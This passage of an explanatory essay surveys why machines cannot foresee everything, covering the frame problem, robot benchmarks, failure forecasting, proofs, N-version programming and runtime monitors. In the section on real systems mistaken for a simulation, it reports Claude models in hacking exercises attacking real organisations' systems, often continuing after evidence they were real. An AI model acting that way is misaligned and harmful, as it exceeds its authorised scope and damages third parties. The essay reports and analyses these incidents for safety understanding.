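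The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still listing those when its bomb goes off.

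R1 had every fact it needed but failed because it did not connect two of them, although people often tell this story to show how much a robot doesn't know. R1D1 failed because it had no time to connect all the facts, so the amount of computation required was as much a problem as knowledge.

Logicians have since made real progress. For the frame problem, Raymond Reiter published an elegant solution in 1991, which needs one statement for each fact instead of one for each pair of an action and a fact. For a robot's tray it reads:

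the tray is full after an action ⟺ the action fills the tray, or the tray was already full and the action does not empty it

The 50,000 statements shrink to about 1,000, and a description of a drive down the corridor no longer has to mention the walls. Later logics added causal rules for indirect effects, such as "whatever is on a wagon moves with it". With that rule and a little time, R1 would have left the wagon where it was.

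McCarthy's answer to the qualification problem was to let a program assume that nothing abnormal will interfere unless its information implies otherwise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed a problem with this approach, using the example of a person who loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at somebody. The logic allowed two outcomes, one in which the victim died and one in which the gun unloaded itself during the wait and the victim lived. Each involved one abnormal change, so the logic gave no basis for choosing between them. Later versions of the logic fixed this problem.

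None of these logics can supply facts that the programmers left out. The statement about the tray is correct only if they listed every action that can empty it, and it becomes false when a visitor walks off with the box. Assuming that nothing is abnormal lets the robot act without checking a thousand conditions, but some of those conditions may be false. A robot that assumes a normal corridor will drive straight through the plastic sheet. Machines that learn now pick up a good deal of everyday knowledge without anyone writing it down, but their knowledge can also have gaps.

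The logics also do little to solve R2D1's problem. Dennett separates the narrow problem of representing change, which McCarthy and Hayes had in mind, from the broad one of using the right knowledge in time. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes the broad problem as explaining, without appealing to magic, how a system can be sensitive to what is relevant in each context. Hubert Dreyfus, whose view Wheeler discusses, partly blamed the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on an inner representation of the world. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, whose proposal is the subject of Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), kept the representations but divided the work among many specialised processes. These run side by side and compete for attention, so no central process has to check every fact for relevance.

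Unlike the undecidability of the halting problem, the qualification problem is not a theorem, and it does not arise everywhere. In chess, a short list of conditions guarantees that a move is possible, because people wrote all the rules. The problem arises in settings that nobody designed as a closed system, where a prediction can be wrong because the list of conditions behind it omits something relevant.

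### Small differences and other people

Even a robot with a perfect list and a computer fast enough to use it would still have to measure the world, and in some situations a tiny measurement error soon becomes a large one. If a robot measures the position of a rolling trolley to within a millimetre, and the error in its prediction doubles every second as the trolley bounces off other things, the prediction may be wrong by a metre after ten seconds. Sensors a thousand times more precise would delay an error of that size by only another ten seconds.

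Mathematicians call this kind of behaviour chaotic. Not everything is chaotic, and a parked trolley, for example, is easy to predict. When something is chaotic, better sensors let the robot predict it only a little further ahead, and each improvement costs more than the last.

People cause a different problem, because they react to what the machine does. A child might block the robot for fun by stepping to whichever side it chooses. The robot tries to predict the child's side so that it can take the other one. If it predicts left, it goes right, the child follows, and the prediction is false. Predicting right fails too. Checker failed because of the same contradiction, with Contrary in the child's place, and more memory or better sensors would not remove it. The robot can still get past by slowing down or waiting for the child to get bored.

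Most people in a corridor are cooperative, and a robot can often predict their movements well enough. But its forecast has to account for how they will respond to its own movements, and those movements depend on the forecast.

### A robot that simulated its choices

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), a group in Bristol, used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a square "hole" that existed only in the software. Robot A had the position of the hole and could calculate, before it moved, what would happen to itself and to others. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole.

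Every half second, A's program ran through the same procedure:

1. It took the current positions and headings of the robots from a tracking system.
2. It simulated about 30 possible moves for A, each for ten seconds into the future, along with the movement of H.
3. It scored the danger to each robot. In the researchers' illustration, 0 meant safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole.
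4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, it chose a move that was safe for A. Otherwise it chose the move that was least dangerous for H, even at some risk to A.

In the first trial, A was alone and reached its goal in every run without falling into the hole. In the second, H headed straight for the hole. In every run, A diverted H by leaving its own route and cutting across H's path, so that H swerved to avoid a collision. A then continued to its goal.

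The third trial added another stand-in for a human, H2. Both were heading for the hole from the same distance, and A had no rule for choosing between them. These are the results of the 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

A had enough time to save one robot in every run, but in 14 runs it saved neither. In the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) uses the videos to explain these failures. A would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn towards that one instead, and lose so much time that both fell in. Winfield calls this dithering, and admits in the comments that saying the robot "changed its mind" was a bit too anthropomorphic.

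The successes depended a lot on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the simulation showed danger for one of them first, and A set off early enough to reach it. Differences too small for the experimenters to control decided whether A saved nobody, one robot or both.

The hesitation also shows a gap in foresight that a count of failures would miss. Each simulation followed a move for ten seconds, as though A would carry it through, but half a second later the program started afresh and could choose differently. A's forecast for H may have been perfectly good, but the program left out A's own next change of direction. Including such changes would have meant simulating sequences of choices. Ten choices in a row cover only five seconds, but with 30 options each time they make 30^10 possible sequences. At 60 simulations a second,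 A would have needed about 300,000 years to try them all.

Starting afresh every half second also let A correct its predictions with new measurements. The simulation assumed that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed, which was not quite true. Starting afresh made A reliable with one robot in danger, but it probably helped to make A unreliable with two, because nothing carried over from one decision to the next.

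A rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" might well have prevented most of the 14 failures. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing whom to rescue, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. Leaving it out is reasonable in an experiment, but a hospital couldn't accept the same omission from a supplier, since almost any choice would have been better than saving nobody.

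Robot A also had advantages that a robot in public would lack. Its programmers had built the hole into its model, and the tracking system supplied every robot's position. The simulation ran on a separate laptop, and the "humans" were robots with very simple programs. Even so, A saved nobody in 42% of the runs with two robots in danger. It succeeded in every run with only one in danger, which shows that limited foresight is still very useful. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, argues that such models could make robots safer, especially when they work in physical contact with people.

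### People cannot foresee everything either

People can't foresee everything their actions will cause either. A porter who pushes a trolley through a swing door has no proof that nobody is standing behind the door, and can't list every condition for a safe delivery or predict where a loose wheel will roll. If computer scientists are right that a computer could carry out any systematic method a person could, then people also have no systematic method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Dennett calls the broad frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI".

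These arguments show that neither people nor machines can be certain of every outcome, so they don't show that machines are less safe than people. Which is safer depends on their failure rates, which can't be worked out by logic alone. People and machines also have different strengths. A person would see at once that the bomb was on the wagon, without considering the colour of the walls, but couldn't simulate thirty courses of action in half a second, as a machine can.

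## Do machines that learn cope better with the unforeseen?

A machine trained on examples can respond sensibly to situations that nobody described to it, so its designers don't have to list every situation in advance. For example, a network trained on 100,000 pictures of doors will usually recognise a door that isn't among them, and nobody could write rules for recognising doors that worked as well. This suggests that a machine that learns should cope better with the unforeseen than one that follows written rules.

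The opposing view is that training only makes the gaps harder to find. An engineer can read the line of code that stopped a ventilator, but a trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule about glass doors, so testers have no specification for that case. The network may also fail on inputs that a person would handle easily, which nobody would think to test. Experiments with robot arms show fairly precisely where each view is right.

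### A robot trained in daylight

Distribution shift occurs when a learned component operates in conditions unlike those in its training data. Suppose developers train the hospital robot to tell open doors from closed ones using 10,000 photographs, all taken in the daytime. The rooms have windows, so in nearly every picture an open doorway is bright and a closed door is dark. Training reinforces any pattern that gives the right answers, and "bright means open" is right for 99% of the photographs. The robot also does well in its tests, which use more photographs from the same week. On its first night shift the rooms are dark, so the robot classifies open doors as closed and waits outside them until morning.

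The developers might have expected mistakes with half-open doors, but not with wide-open ones. One visit at night would have revealed the problem, but nobody suspected that the network relied on brightness. Written rules can also fail when conditions change, as they did on Ariane 5, but a programmer who had written "bright means open" would at least have known that the rule existed.

### Moving the camera and removing the bottle

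Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and good models succeed in over 95% of trials. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see.

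Zhou and colleagues made larger changes. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. It fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. Two of the three models they tested failed every time once an object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and the third failed beyond about 0.4.

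In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks by varying seven things one at a time. The table gives percentage success rates on these tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, both 2025 models, succeeded on 97% and 95% of the unaltered tasks. The last two columns show attempts to do better: a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues retrained on varied scenes, and MCF-Proto, a design from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

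| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | Retrained OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56 | 2 | 93 | 70 |
| Arm's starting position | 32 | 46 | 30 | 66 |
| Object layout | 74 | 32 | 78 | 82 |
| Image noise | 76 | 21 | 89 | 84 |
| Wording | 80 | 70 | 86 | 80 |
| Lighting | 89 | 69 | 95 | 98 |
| Background | 93 | 81 | 94 | 93 |

These figures somewhat understate the models' success, because Fei and colleagues dropped altered tasks that all or most of their baseline models could solve. They still show that new backgrounds do little harm to most of these models, while a moved camera or a different starting position can make them fail far more often. Both changes alter the relation between what the camera shows and how the arm has to move. A camera on the arm's wrist helps a lot, since a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded only 10% of the time after the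 main camera moved.

The good scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because rewording has little effect on a model that hardly uses its instructions. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. The arm also still fetched alphabet soup when they changed the instruction to ask for butter.

A benchmark from November 2026 shows that newer models have similar problems. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 changes at three strengths. Success rates fell from between 79% and 97% on unchanged tasks to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most, to about a third of the normal rate on average. Errors in the reported position of the gripper had the next largest effect.

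Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Motion blur reduced UniVLA to 2% of its normal success rate, while another model kept 69%. Adding distracting text to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.4%, though most of the others kept over 60%. A buyer therefore can't infer one model's weak points from another's. The distracting-text result also complicates the explanation that OpenVLA-OFT ignores its instructions, because extra text could not make it fail if it ignored text completely.

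All of these results come from simulation. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared its simulated results with those from a real robot arm on five tasks under seven conditions. The simulator predicted success rates only roughly, but its estimates of how much of the normal success rate remained after each change were off by only 12 percentage points on average. The comparison covered just one model, so it supports the simulated results but is not conclusive.

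### Several changes at once

Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs, using the model OpenVLA-OFT. It succeeded 57% of the time with a moved camera and 86% with a new background. If the effects of the two changes were independent, it would have succeeded about 49% of the time with both, but it succeeded 38% of the time. The worst pair was a moved camera and a different starting position, with a 19% success rate. All 15 pairs had lower success rates than independence would predict.

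Such averages can't show whether a particular failure needed the combination. To check this, Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, applied six changes to each of 400 starting arrangements, first one at a time and then all together with the same values. The changes affected the camera, the lighting, the image quality, the wording, the arm's starting position and the accuracy of its movements. An interaction failure is an arrangement in which the arm succeeds under each change alone but fails under all six together.

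When six mild changes were applied together, a model called VLA-JEPA failed on 13% of the arrangements. In three quarters of those failed arrangements, it had passed with each change applied alone, so a tester who tried one change at a time would have approved them.

A model can also fail a test with a single change yet succeed when everything changes at once. With medium changes, OpenVLA-OFT did this on 13.75% of the arrangements, and on another 13.5% it passed each single-change test but failed the combination. The two effects almost cancelled out, so the overall success rate did not show that more than a quarter of the outcomes had changed. Chance may explain some of these differences for VLA-JEPA, which chooses its movements partly at random, but it is a poor explanation for OpenVLA-OFT, which does not.

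Sawada and Kasahara tested only eight of the 64 possible combinations of six changes: none, each one alone, and all six. Their results therefore can't show whether a typical failure needs two changes or five, which a tester would need to know to choose a covering array. There are few enough combinations to test them all.

### What more training achieves

Fei and colleagues produced the retrained model in the table using over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate after a camera change rose from 56% to 93%. With a different starting position, the one kind of change missing from the new training data, it rose only from 22% to 30%. So training can fix a weakness without anyone writing a rule for each camera angle, but somebody first has to think of varying the angle. The training angles were only five degrees away from the test angles, so the improvement doesn't show how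 the model would do with a very different view.

Broader training helps robots cope with some changes that nobody deliberately included in their training. Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5, which was first trained on pictures and text from the web, with a smaller model without that training. On tasks for a single arm, visual changes cut the success rate by 8% for π0.5 and by 29% for the smaller model. Rewording the instruction hurt π0.5 more, cutting its success rate by 19%, compared with less than 1% for the smaller model, which probably ignored the words.

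The models are also improving. The best 2025 model that Fei and colleagues tested without retraining succeeded on 70% of the altered tasks. By October 2026, *RoboSeed* (2026) reported a model that succeeded on 80% with no extra training. This is good progress for one year, but the model still failed one task in five. Retraining also carries a risk, because other parts of a machine may depend on the old behaviour, as Waymo's rule about priority vehicles did.

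### Games without instructions

Language models have improved much faster at handling a different kind of novelty. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%, figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

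The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game when the software retained its reasoning, though no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. A model can therefore seem incapable because of the software around it, just as the Waymo car lacked a record of the police officer's signal.

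GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. It took notes on the rules of each unfamiliar game in a compact notation it had made up. This is strong evidence that trained machines can do more than repeat what they have practised.

Performance in the ARC Prize games is much weaker evidence about physical robots. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The player can also think for as long as it likes between turns, and a wrong move usually does little harm. A hospital robot that explored in the same way might drive through a plastic sheet before learning what it was. A model like Astra might well work out from a picture why the sheet was there, which would be a real advance on a list of known objects, but this wouldn't help a robot arm grasp a bottle after somebody had moved the arm's camera.

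### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Language models have also faced an unforeseen situation outside a game, with worse results. Anthropic tests its Claude models with hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another machine. In four incidents, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September it added the fourth and published a detailed analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

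The incidents have the form of an interaction failure. The instruction would have been harmless on a closed network. The open connection would have been less dangerous if the instructions had described it accurately and listed the systems the model could attack, which none of them did. Anthropic concedes that it had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its scope.

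In its September analysis, Anthropic blames the models as well as the people who set up the exercises, because the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

The clearest case is Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. It usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw pieces of the original evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could interpret the evidence, but did it worse in the middle of a task.

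The other two models that Anthropic studied closely made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it continued the attack.

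A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe. But the search is weak evidence of how the models behave when the conditions occur together, because that happened so rarely. In a simulated copy of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because this time the models that concluded they were in a simulation were right.

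Anthropic believes that proper network isolation would have prevented the four incidents. That is plausible, but isolation can't be the whole remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there. A hospital robot could face a similar mixture of signals if a technician left it in test mode on a working ward.

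### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When millions of people use a machine, even very rare failures will happen to somebody. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) devised a way to estimate from a small test how bad the worst cases will be in a much larger deployment.

Their method depends on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question might get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The researchers therefore estimate *p*, the probability that a question produces the harmful behaviour, for every question in the test. They convert each probability into a score:

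score = −ln(−ln *p*)

For the riskiest questions, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

In terms of probabilities, if the riskiest question has a *p* of 10^−*k*, then *k* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which *k* halves:

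| Number of questions | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no failure. But 100,000 questions would probably include one that produced a harmful answer about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but the forecast is still far more informative than a clean test record. By the rule of three, 900 questions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 300. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The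 researchers never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, while popular models receive billions.

Estimating such small probabilities can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

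Someone still has to decide which behaviour to look for and write a check that recognises it. Jones and colleagues also assume that questions in deployment will resemble those in the test, and they did not study distribution shift. Their method could have forecast the Claude incidents only if the test had already included exercises with that combination of instructions and surroundings.

As a partial remedy, OpenAI's researchers feed a model past conversations from real users before releasing it and examine the new replies, so they can look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour as well as count known ones. The Decoder reports that they tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they recorded their forecasts of how often behaviours would occur before looking at data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that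 when the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from difficult prompts. But past conversations can't include new uses, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method becomes less precise as events get rarer.

Applying these forecasts to robots would be harder. A robot that always responds to the same input in the same way has no probability between zero and one to measure, so engineers would need a substitute, such as how close it came to hitting something. They could then extrapolate from near misses to collisions. But the hospital robot's camera detected nothing in the corridor with the plastic sheet, so its records would have shown plenty of clearance until it drove through the sheet.

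## Can proofs, monitors and safe stops make up for missing foresight?

Designers who cannot list every dangerous situation can still try to limit the harm from those they miss. They can prove that a program follows a rule for all inputs, run several programs and compare their answers, let a simple program overrule a complicated one, or have the machine stop when it cannot continue. None of these defences requires anyone to identify the dangerous combination of inputs in advance, but each depends on an assumption that an unforeseen input can make false.

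### A proof about braking

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, written so precisely that a computer can check every step. Suppose the hospital robot regularly measures the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle ahead. A rule lets it travel at up to speed *v* until the next check only if

*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Here *T* is the time between checks and *b* is the rate at which the brakes slow the robot. The first term is the distance the robot may cover before the next check, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. If the condition fails, the robot brakes.

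The proof that it never hits the obstacle takes four steps:

1. A parked robot needs no distance to stop, so it starts with enough room.
2. If the rule lets the robot travel, it covers at most *vT* before the next check. At least *v*²/(2*b*) remains, which is enough to stop from speed *v*.
3. If the robot brakes, its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap to the obstacle, so there is still enough room.
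4. The robot therefore has room to stop at every moment, and the gap never closes.

This covers every speed and every distance, which no set of tests could do. Undecidability is no obstacle, because it rules out a method for all programs and not a proof about one. But the proof uses four assumptions about the world:

- The obstacle does not move.
- The measured distance is never greater than the true one.
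- The brakes always achieve at least *b*.
- The check always runs on time.

A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs 1.275 metres to stop if it runs checks every 0.1 seconds and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The proof that this distance is enough assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the braking, a robot that starts with exactly that much room hits the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second, even though the proof is still correct.

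### Cheaper proofs and harder specifications

Until recently, few companies could afford such proofs, because experts had to write them by hand. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring them into mainstream software engineering, and results since then support this. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 one statement at a time and up to thirty attempts to prove each. A proof checker rejected every faulty attempt and returned the error. A single proof of this kind can take an expert days, but the model proved all 4,257 statements in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time, and another 217 about standard libraries of the programming language Rust.

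People had already written those statements, so the model only had to prove them. Writing the program as well is harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the specifications for 43 software projects and asked for both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 of the projects.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, with little human guidance. The new version is in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Claude then proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original.

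The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had another Claude agent test the rewritten library with 105 million runs on deliberately awkward inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, an impressive result given that such errors have troubled zlib for decades. It found two bugs outside the proof. One was in the code that reads archive files, which no theorem covered, and a 156-byte file that gave a false size could crash it. The other was in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

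The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because it does not require the compressor to make anything smaller. A "compressor" and decompressor that both returned the data unchanged would satisfy it. Claude's version does compress, and it passed the library's existing tests.

As proofs become easier to produce, much of the difficulty moves to the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) predicts this shift as AI agents get better at code and proofs, and *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that the quality of the specification was still a bottleneck when AI models wrote the specification too. Even careful people get specifications wrong. Ye's team reviewed all of theirs by hand, but a later audit found several errors. The audit accepted formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the sample code was wrong.

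De Moura welcomes the change because writing a specification forces people to think clearly, and argues that failed proofs expose wrong assumptions. This is true of assumptions that contradict each other or the code. But a proof checker will accept "the floor is dry" even if the floor is wet, since nothing in the mathematics conflicts with it. A compression library can have a short and nearly complete specification because people invented the format. But nobody has a formula for what counts as a person in a corridor, so a proof about the robot has to start after its software has classified what is there.

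### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second copy of a program protects against broken hardware but not against a fault in the program, as NATS found when its backup stopped on the same flight plan as the primary. N-version programming is intended to protect against such faults. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

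*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment, which ran a million more. The versions were good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

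The shared failures arose because the programmers had found the same things difficult, not because they had copied from each other, and they involved versions from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, but rounding makes this wrong in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways.

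Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped propose the method, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the student programmers had not followed a rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a better process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

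In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. Counting identical faults is also the wrong test of independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested statistically whether failures coincided. A NASA study did so with programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and it too rejected independence.

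The reply is convincing that the versions did not fail independently. Voting still helped a great deal in Knight and Leveson's data, and they never claimed it was useless. A single version failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a voting group of three failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed about once.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using programs written in three programming languages by AI models from several companies.

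| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three that vote | about 40 | 131 |

The AI versions were better individually, but voting improved them much less. Many of them calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Voting removed mistakes made by only one version in a group of three, including those of a program that had failed over 10,000 times, but not mistakes shared by two of the three. No group failed more than 419 times, and those that failed at all averaged about 416, so nearly all the remaining failures came from this one error. The two experiments generated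 their random tests separately, so the columns can be compared only roughly.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a larger study, which used twelve AI models on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would allow. A manufacturer who wants programs that make different mistakes should therefore at least use different models.

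The benefit of voting is especially hard to establish for very safe systems. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's safety about a thousandfold.

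Redundant programs are also useful as an alarm. When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its programs disagreed, and the Airbus A310, whose flap control disconnected and left the crew to use backup procedures. But the alarm doesn't go off when both programs make the same mistake, so if both classify the corridor with the plastic sheet as empty, the robot keeps going.

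### The doer and the checker

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks a machine's actions while the machine is running and can overrule them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, calls the complicated program that controls the machine the "doer" and the monitor the "checker". The doer may contain learned components that nobody can fully verify. The checker is ordinary software, small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct, and the design relies on it alone for safety.

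A checker is appealing because it can catch the doer's errors without identifying their cause. Koopman gives an example of how little fixing surprises one by one can achieve. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise every million miles. If there are only 100 kinds, a billion miles of testing will reveal each about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each equally rare, the same testing will reveal about 1% of them. Once those are fixed, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

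The braking rule makes a good checker. Solving it for the speed gives the highest speed allowed at each distance:

*v* = −*bT* + √(*b*²*T*² + 2*bd*)

With the same brakes and the same interval between checks as before, the limits are:

| Clear distance ahead (metres) | Highest speed allowed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 |

Together these limits form a safety envelope, a boundary between permitted and forbidden states. If the doer commands 1.5 metres per second with one metre clear, the checker blocks the command. The checker applies the same limit whether the doer misclassified a trolley as a shadow or received a speed that was not a number.

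To stay simple, the envelope has to be cautious. To allow for a person who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the checker must add the distance that person could cover before the robot stops. A robot also moving at that speed would need about 3.7 metres of clear floor instead of 1.275. In a corridor where somebody is always within a metre, the robot's speed limit would be less than half a metre per second. A hospital might well accept that speed, but a supplier whose robots are always late has a reason to loosen the limits.

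The checker also depends on *d*. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 30 centimetres, engineers can subtract 30 centimetres from every reading. No such margin helps when the software misses an object completely. With the plastic sheet across the corridor, the camera might report twenty clear metres, and the checker would approve any speed the robot can reach.

One of Koopman's slides lists ways to make the parts of a self-driving car safe, such as conventional testing for the controls and a doer and checker for the planning. For perception based on machine learning, it shows three question marks instead of a method. In the examples that follow, a vision system misses a person next to a light pole and a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle. Such failures depend on a combination of ordinary things, and a checker that uses the same camera and the same network will fail in the same way.

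The most useful improvement is therefore to give the checker a different kind of sensor. An ultrasonic sensor, which times the echo of a sound, would probably detect the plastic sheet because it does not rely on light. It could miss soft materials that absorb sound, so the benefit depends on how rarely both sensors miss the same object. Knight and Leveson studied the same question in separately written programs, although a camera and an ultrasonic sensor have less in common than two programmers with similar training.

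### Stopping is also an action

When the checker refuses a plan, the machine usually falls back to a safe stop, such as pulling over. This is the state a machine enters when it cannot continue, and the car industry calls it a "minimal risk condition". Some risk remains, and the machine may be wrong about the facts that determine the least risky place to stop.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic.

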